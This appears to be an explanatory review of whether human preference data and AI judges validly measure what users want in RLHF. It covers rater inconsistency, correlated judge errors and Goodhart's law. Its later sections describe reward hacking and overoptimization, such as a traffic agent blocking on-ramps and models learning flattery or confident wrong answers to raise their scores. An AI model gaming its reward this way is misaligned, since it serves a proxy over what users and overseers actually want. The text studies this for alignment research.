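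Not all of that share is error, since people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and colleagues (2025), who tried two ways of weakening the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response. A correlation with length shows a problem only to the extent that it exceeds people's own preference for length, and nobody has an independent measure of that preference.

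Other simple features of a response raise the same question. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's comparisons and measured how well each separated chosen from rejected responses, on a scale where .50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All scored below .74. Adding each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt raised the best score to .84. Raters have good reasons to care about toxicity and refusals, so the higher score doesn't by itself mean that the models had learned a bias.

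Replacing preferences with rubrics doesn't necessarily remove the bias towards longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses met more of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), however, tested 21 AI judges and found almost no bias towards wordiness, though only under one set of instructions. Two judges already in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above .95, but the order of the responses noticeably influenced them.

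### Agreement among AI judges

Developers often ask several AI judges and trust the majority. This works well if the judges make mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure what is lost when they don't. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

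Their ten judges had an average error correlation of .206, so the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × .206), or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise this number less and less, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is just under 5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation between judges' errors, .39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A developer would have seen all nine agree on the wrong verdict for 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

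More accurate judges still share errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91% to 93% of comparisons. Their errors correlated .56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. The researchers could not identify the cause. They found that item difficulty did not explain the correlation, and they mention common training data as one possibility.

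Common training data would produce this pattern. Suppose two companies train reward models on the same comparisons, in which most raters chose the answer that gave 1859 as the canal's date. Both models will tend to give higher scores to flat, confident dates. If both then score a new confident answer highly, their agreement shows that they learned the same preference from the raters, which we already knew. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two models are closer to one method used twice than to two methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability. The invented table has the same weakness. Its reward model learned from human choices, and its AI judge may have learned from similar ones, so even the .45 correlation between methods may overstate how well they measure correctness.

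These studies could count shared errors only because they had trusted answers to compare the verdicts with. Where no such answers exist, a shared mistake looks the same as a correct consensus. The remedy is to add a method that is likely to go wrong in different ways. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, though the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%, but the GPT, Claude and Grok models reached 93.3% as a group of three, so independence can make up for only some inaccuracy. To learn whether users got the answers they wanted, developers may have to observe what people do as well as what they report, as Rhemtulla and colleagues recommended to psychologists after Maul's experiments.

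## Whether a preference exists before the question is asked

Maul's respondents gave orderly answers to blank questions, so orderly answers can't show that there was anything to measure. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) ask first whether the attribute being measured exists. On their causal account, a test is valid only if it does and variation in the attribute causes variation in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, and preference data would too if raters have preferences between AI responses and those preferences determine which response they pick.

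### Existence and causation

Borsboom had worked out the argument in his 2003 dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. The argument starts from a truism: "If something does not exist, then one cannot measure it." If an attribute exists but has no effect on a test's scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all. Borsboom also separates validity, which is a fact about a test whether or not anyone knows it, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether the test is valid.

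Neither condition requires a definition. Borsboom cites a study in which a number of theorists each defined intelligence slightly differently, but they could still have been talking about the same thing. Line 1 of the argument, that there is no agreed definition of what preference data should measure, therefore doesn't imply that the data are invalid. Line 2, that nobody can *show* the data to be valid, is only a claim about validation.

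In another respect the account is more demanding than that of Cronbach and Meehl, who looked for the correlations a theory predicts. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores. For preference data, that means finding out how raters get from reading two responses to clicking on one, including whether they read both to the end.

On this account, however, a noisy measure can still be valid. Borsboom says that unreliability has no direct bearing on validity. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram still measures weight, because heavier people push the needle further. Raters who contradict themselves may likewise have a preference that they express badly.

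Nobody has a stored preference between two paragraphs that a model wrote a moment ago, just as a diner has none between two soups they have never tried. The diner may still prefer one soup because of a lasting taste for salt. The existence condition is therefore reasonable if it requires a lasting taste, value or need that bears on the two responses. The causal condition can fail even when the rater has such a taste, value or need. For example, a rater who wants correct dates may still click the left-hand response every time to finish sooner.

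### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort ratings by what produced them in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). The examples of unstable answers below come from their study. In each of these, one person scored the same response more than once on a scale up to 100. The Suez example is invented.

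| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | A chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view while answering, out of whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Artifact of the instrument | The rater misreads the task or rushes it | A response that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
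| Settled preference | The rater has a lasting taste or value | A rater who knows when the Suez Canal opened picks 1869 every time |

A non-attitude fails the existence condition, and an artifact fails the causal one. Constructed preferences are harder to classify. A rater may care about both balance and straight answers, and the neutral reply about Kanye West can look balanced or evasive. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many such considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. If so, the rater's considerations do exist and do cause the score, but a single rating reflects only the ones that came to mind at the time.

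The distinction matters because each case has a different remedy. A developer should leave non-attitudes out of the training data, ask the question more carefully when a preference is constructed, and repair the task when a response is an artifact.

### Opinions that change between interviews

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) uses surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

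On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers four years apart were about as similar as their answers two years apart. If people had simply been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have been less similar. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the question and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

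Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the pattern of answers changes dramatically. People who are forced to choose between two AI responses don't have that option.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), they asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets paid almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

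Lichtenstein and Slovic found that students often chose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so these were not random slips. The researchers suggested that people attend mostly to the odds when choosing, but start from the amount they could win when setting a price.

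Developers ask raters either to choose between responses or to score each one separately. If raters reverse their preferences as the students did, the two formats will produce different reward models from the same people. Each format could still pass a reliability test, because the students' reversals were regular.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

A rater can answer consistently and still be answering the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam. One response explains how examiners set the pass mark, one consoles the user and one offers a study plan. Each of the three raters would pick a different response as the most helpful, and would make the same choice if asked again a week later.

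Psychologists call the missing property *measurement invariance*. It holds when people with the same attribute have the same chance of giving each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | attribute, group) = P(score | attribute)

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh describe the failure as bias. A test question is biased if answers depend on group membership even among people who do not differ in the attribute. The three raters might want the same things from an assistant and disagree only about which of those things "helpful" refers to. Their scores would then differ even though the attribute did not.

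A developer who mistook this for a difference in values might train a separate model for each rater, when rewording the question would be enough. Asking the raters again won't reveal the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing how different groups answer particular questions and interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria. A definition helps only partly, because its own terms need interpreting. "Assists the user", for example, can be read in the same three ways.

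### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the responses. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about child trafficking. Ghafouri and colleagues selected pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

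The share of *raters* with at least one inconsistent pair differs far more, at 27% in PRISM and 91% in PluriHarms. Most of this gap arises because PluriHarms raters had nearly seven pairs each, while PRISM raters had fewer than two. If every pair within a dataset were equally likely to be inconsistent, we would expect about 32% of PRISM raters and 95% of PluriHarms raters to have at least one inconsistent pair.

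The median of raters' individual inconsistency rates gives a fairer comparison. For PluriHarms it is 36.7%, close to the overall rate. For PRISM it is 56.4%, nearly three times the overall rate, probably because the two PRISM figures come from different sets of pairs. The paper also gives a much larger count for PRISM, with 24,138 inconsistent pairs among 43,933, or 54.9%, which is close to the median.

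None of these figures measures instability alone. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater scored a different response and may have had good reason to score it differently. The larger set of pairs probably contains many more cases like this.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those one request was plainly more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore did a second count, in which the three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words counted as inconsistent only if the scores were more than 30 points apart. For the other four, they counted cases where the rater scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. This left 78 inconsistencies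 out of 673, or 11.6%.

Wording mattered most for technical requests. Two of them asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. The average score fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so many raters scored the second wording lower. Only 5% of raters were inconsistent about two harmless questions on the education of Goldman Sachs executives. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and someone else might think the phrase "ignoring alarms" makes the first reactor request worse than the second.

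To find the causes of the contradictions, the researchers narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In that last case, the rater gave 63 and then 85 to a response that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

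We can infer little about preference data in general from these proportions, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent, which excluded settled preferences. They also assigned the categories largely by content. If they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might have about a greeting, they tended to call the contradiction a non-attitude. This helps explain why all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. They acknowledge both limits, and add that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical from outside.

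*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests this more directly. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves, so they had some stake in the answers. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining 32% may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

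The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on pairs in which someone had called one option "much better" than the other. This gives a clearer signal, but it removes weak preferences along with non-attitudes.

### Harsh raters and consistent raters

Contradictions matter more if they change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each PluriHarms rater's inconsistency on a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with a ratio:

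inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for requests about self-harm vary as much as scores for requests picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so treating everyone's scores alike makes the overall verdict more permissive too.

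The scale could produce this link. Suppose two raters rank ten requests in the same order, but one scores everything 40 points higher than a neutral rater would and the other 40 points lower. Scores can't go above 100 or below 0.

| | Five requests on the theme | Five milder requests | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.04 |
| Lenient rater | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 |

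Neither rater has contradicted themselves, and the harsh one appears far more consistent only because most of the serious requests reach the top of the scale. The ratio also counts real distinctions as inconsistency, because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A developer who removed the "inconsistent" rater would be removing a lenient one, and would probably get a more cautious model without more reliable data.

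Removing inconsistent raters also changes fewer verdicts than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They say it flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, but in their detailed results, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when only the consistent half voted, or 11.3%. Another 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half voted. Together these make 18.7%, so the reported figure probably adds the two experiments' results.

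Many of these verdicts were close to begin with. The researchers drew five raters at a time and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Li and colleagues had aimed for 64% of their requests to come from the middle of the range, where people disagree. A small change in who votes can flip a borderline verdict, and choosing raters at random would flip some too. The raters also judged requests rather than AI responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about preferences between responses.

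### A weak preference or none at all

Economists and statisticians can explain these contradictions with a *random-utility* model, in which each option's appeal to a person varies a little from one occasion to the next. The person usually picks the option they like more, but not always. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula expresses as a score gap of 1.1 points. On this view, we should expect contradictions when two options are close in appeal, and they are no reason to doubt that a preference exists.

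The trouble is that quite different groups of people can produce the same 75%:

| Raters | Choose A | Give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A three times in four | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half always pick A and half toss a coin | 75% | 75% |
| Three-quarters always pick A and a quarter always pick B | 75% | 100% |

A reward model trained on one answer from each person would learn the same 1.1-point gap in all three cases. Yet the people in the top row have weak preferences, half of those in the middle row have none, and those in the bottom row have settled preferences that conflict. Asking everyone twice would distinguish these cases, but only because we already know that they are the only possibilities.

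We don't know this with real data. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is close to Converse's thirteen in twenty. If every miss was a change of sides, we would see 68% either if everyone picked their favourite four times in five, or if 36% of people had settled preferences and the rest tossed a coin. Asking a third time would not help, because on both accounts 52% would give the same answer all three times. The two accounts predict different results only at the fourth asking, when 41% would have given the same answer every time on the first account and 44% on the second.

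Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to extending such models, but answer that the errors they found are systematic. Random errors cancel out when a developer collects enough comparisons. Raters who choose at random make the gap between A and B look smaller but leave A ahead. But if a phrase makes most raters more lenient, more ratings will only make the wrong average more precise. The reactor requests fit this answer well, but the greetings don't, since someone who scores "Hi there!" at 10, 50 and 100 seems to be adding random noise.

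A group's average preference can be stable even when individual preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people react to advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The reliability was .975 when the advertisements carried a label and .966 when they did not. This is good evidence that the group's average is repeatable. But everyone used the same interface, and if most people reacted to it in the same way, that reaction would be repeatable too.

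On the causal account, we learn more by changing something that matters and seeing whether the verdict changes than by repeating the question. Chen and colleagues tested AI judges this way. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for validity, which Borsboom would deny. Suppose someone picks one response three times in four, but switches when we put a wrong date into it. Their choices were noisy but did depend on accuracy, whereas a wrong date would not affect the choices of someone picking at random.

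Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing unstable answers or giving them less weight improves the trained model. The nearest evidence comes from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. The trained models did better in 32 of 36 tests, though often only slightly. One model's win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

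Huang and colleagues, though, call a rater "reliable" if the rater tends to agree with a consensus that they infer from everyone's answers. They assume that each comparison has a true preference behind it. In the Suez example, where 70 raters in 100 picked the wrong date, this method could count a rater who knew the right date as unreliable. One of their two datasets didn't identify the raters, so they used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in. No one has yet shown that removing people who contradict *themselves* produces a better model.

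### No single thing to define

Line 4, that alignment must wait for a definition, depends on there being a definition to find, and there may not be one. People traded jade as a single stone for centuries, until a French chemist showed in 1863 that the name covered two different minerals. More thought would not have uncovered the chemical formula of jade, because the two minerals have different formulas.

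"Preference" may be a similar case. In a single set of recorded choices, raters can be acting on a wish for correct dates, a reaction to one alarming phrase, any of three readings of "helpful", or no opinion at all. The only definition that covers all of these is that the rater picked one response over another, which is the operational definition again, with the same problems.

This makes line 1 more serious, because more research might never produce the definition. It also makes line 4 less reasonable, since developers would be waiting for something that doesn't exist. Traders could sell jade without a formula for it, but a chemist needed to distinguish the two minerals called jade. A developer can similarly ask about accuracy and warmth in separate questions, let raters say they have no opinion, and repeat some comparisons to see which answers stay the same. Some of the resulting measures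 may be valid even if "preference" as a whole is not a measurable attribute. For example, nearly everyone who asks when the Suez Canal opened wants the right year and will still want it next week, but many of them may have no view about how a chatbot should say hello.

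## What optimization does to a proxy in theory

Suppose a developer takes this advice, asks raters about accuracy separately, and gets scores that track whether answers are right. All the evidence for that correlation comes from responses produced before any model was trained to score well. Training changes the responses, so the correlation may no longer hold.

*Goodhart's law* holds that once people start aiming at a measure, it stops being a good one. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and others later reworded it as a general rule. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a case from 1902. French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so they paid for rat corpses. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered thousands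 of tails, but rats without tails began to run through the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

*Overoptimization*, a narrower idea than Goodhart's law, means optimizing a proxy past the point where the target stops improving. A simple model shows that Goodhart's law can apply to a measure without any overoptimization.

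### A proxy as target plus error

Write the proxy score of a response as

U = V + X

where V is its value on the target and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a response scores 4, how good should we expect it to be? Nothing in this set-up distinguishes V from X, so on average each supplies half of the score, and the expected target is 2. In general, a score of *u* implies an expected target of *u*/2. The developer gets only half of what the score promises, but always gains by pushing it higher.

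Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula that also covers normal errors that depend on the target. At high scores, the expected target is roughly the score multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where *a* is the variance of the target, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is one half. If the error varies more than the target and tends to be high where the target is low, *a* + *c* can be negative, and then higher scores mean worse responses. But in that case the proxy and the target are negatively correlated from the start, so an ordinary validation study could find the problem. As long as everything is normal, a positive correlation on undisturbed data is a good reason to keep optimising.

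Goodhart's law still holds here, but in a form that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. Across all responses in the first example, the proxy's correlation with the target is .71. Among responses that score above 3, roughly the top 2%, it is only .31, and it approaches zero as we raise the cut-off. The score becomes a poor guide to which of these responses is best, but their average quality keeps rising with the cut-off.

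### Heavy tails

The result changes if large errors are more common than the bell curve allows. In a standard normal distribution, values above 4 are about 700 times rarer than values above 2. A *heavy-tailed* distribution falls off much more slowly. In one standard example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, errors above 20 are about an eighth as common as errors above 10. If the target is still standard normal and independent of the error, the expected target works out as follows:

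| Proxy score | Expected target, normal error | Expected target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, the expected target peaks at about 1, at a score of a little over 3, and then falls back towards 0, the average for unselected responses. A score of 20 requires either an extreme error or an extremely good response, and the error is far more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected target returns to its average whenever the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's. They also prove that the expected target rises without limit if the independent error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit.

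Ordinary validation would not reveal the difference. The heavy-tailed proxy correlates .50 with the target on undisturbed responses, about as well as the imaginary anxiety test correlated with sweating palms. The errors that matter are in the tail, where a validation study has the least data. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. A developer who checks 100 responses has a 90% chance of seeing no such response. A training run that answers 31,000 prompts, as InstructGPT's did, would produce about 31, and the algorithm would make each one more probable.

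Kwa and colleagues show that RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model can't reliably stop training from exploiting the reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in 100,000 answers, the starting model gives a response that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. If training raises the frequency to once in 1,000, the average score rises by about 10 points. The drift, usually measured by KL divergence, is less than 0.005 because the model still answers as before 99.9% of the time. The model therefore gets a much higher score with almost no penalty, but its answers are no better for users.

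Light tails are not enough either, if the size of the error depends on the target. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy measures very good and very bad responses perfectly, but for middling ones, with targets between −1 and 1, it has errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of the target, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet a response that scores 6 is almost certainly a middling one with a lucky error, because responses with a true value of 6 hardly exist. However high the score, the expected target never gets above 1 once lucky errors dominate. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the middling responses need the least luck, but the conclusion survives.)

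With independent heavy-tailed errors, extreme optimization ends up no better than no optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law and distinguish it from a strong form, in which optimization does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form by making heavy-tailed errors largest where the target is smallest, so that the highest scores go to the worst responses. For example, a flattering response may gain extra points because it abandons accuracy to agree with the user.

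Kwa and colleagues had an open-source reward model score 16,000 responses. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the model's errors are light-tailed. If those errors were also independent of the target, optimization should have been safe. Experiments had already found that it wasn't, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the target.

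### What a proxy leaves out

Limited resources are one source of such dependence. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a platform that wants advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and a healthy community. It rewards its recommendation system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. Users have limited attention, so beyond some point the system can increase revenue only by reducing something else the platform wants.

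In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint limits the total amount of all attributes, and each attribute has a minimum. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, so it would not have finished optimizing.

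A reward model takes the whole response as input, but it learns what to reward from raters' choices. A quality that raters could not detect, such as the correctness of a date they never looked up, has little influence on those choices, so the reward can omit it.

The philosopher Sven Neth works through a small example. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supposes that we care about two things, *x* and *y*, and that the target is their sum. We could think of them as the pleasantness and the accuracy of an answer. Neither can be negative, and resources are limited:

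2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Sharing resources equally maximizes the target. Then 2ˣ = 10, so *x* and *y* are each about 3.32 and the target is about 6.64. Now suppose we can measure only *x* and use it as the proxy. Optimization drives *y* to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and the target are both about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on where we started. If the system first uses up any spare resources on *x* and only then begins to sacrifice *y*, the target changes like this:

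| Starting point (x, y) | Target at the start | Target when spare resources run out | Target at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6.00 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.25 |

In both cases the target rises at first and then falls, which is overoptimization. Starting from (3, 3), we end up worse off than if we had done nothing. Starting from (2, 2), we end up slightly better off but lose most of the initial gain.

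### How much the target has to be like a number

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition, called compactness, under which optimizing a proxy does harm. Roughly, it requires that if we keep changing the world in any direction, we eventually either run out of resources or make things worse than any level we choose. Given compactness, they prove that optimization can make people arbitrarily badly off, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If *y* could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the system would take it there to raise *x* from 4.25 to 4.32, and the target would drop to −5.68.

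Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts from (2, 2) gains, because *y* can't go below 0. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any target with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we map *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. Optimising *x* from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds.

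Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is best overall, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Fully optimising the proxy can't produce the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves us worse off than we are now if Actual Balance holds. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

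These conditions require progressively less of the target. Compactness treats it as a quantity on a scale like Celsius, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions but differences are meaningful. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and the ranking can have gaps. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Requiring less is useful when nobody has defined the target. People who disagree about what "helpful" means, and who doubt that helpfulness is a quantity at all, could still agree that an answer with no regard for accuracy is worse than what they get today, however pleasant it is. That agreement is enough to predict that training for pleasantness alone will eventually do harm.

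A definition would not prevent the harm either. Suppose everyone agreed that helpfulness was exactly *x* + *y*. A developer who could measure only *x* would know what the proxy omitted, but training on *x* would still drive *y* to 0. Neth describes this as a dilemma: we can't write down and use a utility function broad enough to include everything we value, and a narrow one that we can use is likely to fail as a proxy. Line 4 of the argument, that alignment can't rely on preference proxies until somebody finds a definition, therefore overstates what a definition would achieve. Line 3, that we can't rely on a measure for training unless we can show that it is valid, is also incomplete, because a measure that passed every validity test on undisturbed responses could still fail in training.

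### Proxies that correlate with the target

People often choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want, not because it is part of what they want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, meaning the way the system behaved before optimization. They say *reward hacking* occurs when a system optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, the start from (2, 2) involved overoptimization but no reward hacking.

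One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A system trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps stood still. The true reward, where higher is better, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from normal driving could not have shown that the correlation would fail when cars did.

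The definition also leads to a guarantee. For a chatbot that gives single responses, and with both gains measured in standard deviations,

gain in target ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Here *r* is the correlation between proxy and target under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained model has moved from that policy. A model that gives only the better-scoring half of the base policy's responses, each twice as often, has a χ² of 1. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations. With a correlation of .90, the target is certain to improve by at least 0.40 standard deviations. With a correlation of .60, the guaranteed improvement is zero even after this mild selection, though the target may well improve anyway.

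To use the formula, a developer has to know *r*, which measures the proxy's validity. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate it because they chose the true rewards themselves. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for what people want. A developer without such a stand-in may still be able to estimate a lower limit for *r*. Cronbach and Meehl did this for a test of creativity, estimating that at least 36% of its variation was valid. That lower limit is a correlation of .60, exactly the point where the guarantee runs out in this example.

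Correlations can also mislead because of who supplied the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine that medical experts ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward jargon in answers for everyone else too. The researchers also point out that nobody can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, as confidence and correctness might in answers to easy questions. Optimization is likely to produce confident answers that are wrong, because a model can learn to sound sure of a date more easily than it can learn the date.

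### Legible and faithful proxies

John and colleagues describe the general mechanism as a pressure rather than a certainty. It arises when something important depends on the proxy and people or systems can raise the proxy in ways that don't serve the goal, even if nobody intends to cheat. RLHF meets both conditions, but the pressure can be weak if the proxy is hard to raise without achieving the goal. Biologists think some animal signals are honest for this reason. Checking a stated date against historical records comes close to being that hard to game, but asking a rater whether the date sounds right does not.

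They also explain why people use proxies. Whoever sets the incentives needs something *legible*, meaning something they can observe and reward. They can't foresee every consequence of rewarding it, and they have to reduce many considerations to a single ranking to choose consistently between options. A recorded choice between two responses is about as legible as a measure can be, but it omits nearly everything the rater thought about them.

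Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in their commentary *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that legibility often comes at the expense of fidelity, meaning how well the proxy captures the goal. They apply this to how researchers validate measures. Evidence of validity is supposed to come from several sources, including a theory of the construct, but researchers tend to keep the sources that are easy to report, such as correlations between a test's items, and drop the rest, which the commentary calls "proxy pruning". For example, some researchers rate a measure of well-being more highly if it correlates more strongly with income, governance and freedom. It isn't clear why a stronger correlation should count in the measure's favour unless they have first said whether they mean happiness, satisfaction with life or something else.

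The same could happen to reward models. The share of held-out comparisons that a reward model gets right is a convenient number for developers to compete on. If they do, this share becomes a proxy for validity, and they have an incentive to raise it in ways that make the reward model no better for training.

### Changing the proxy, combining several, and stopping early

In Neth's example, fully optimizing the proxy gives a result about 2.4 points worse than the best possible. Measuring and maximizing the real target would be worthwhile if the resources required were worth less than those 2.4 points. When they are worth more, or nobody knows how to measure and maximize the target, there are remedies that require fewer resources.

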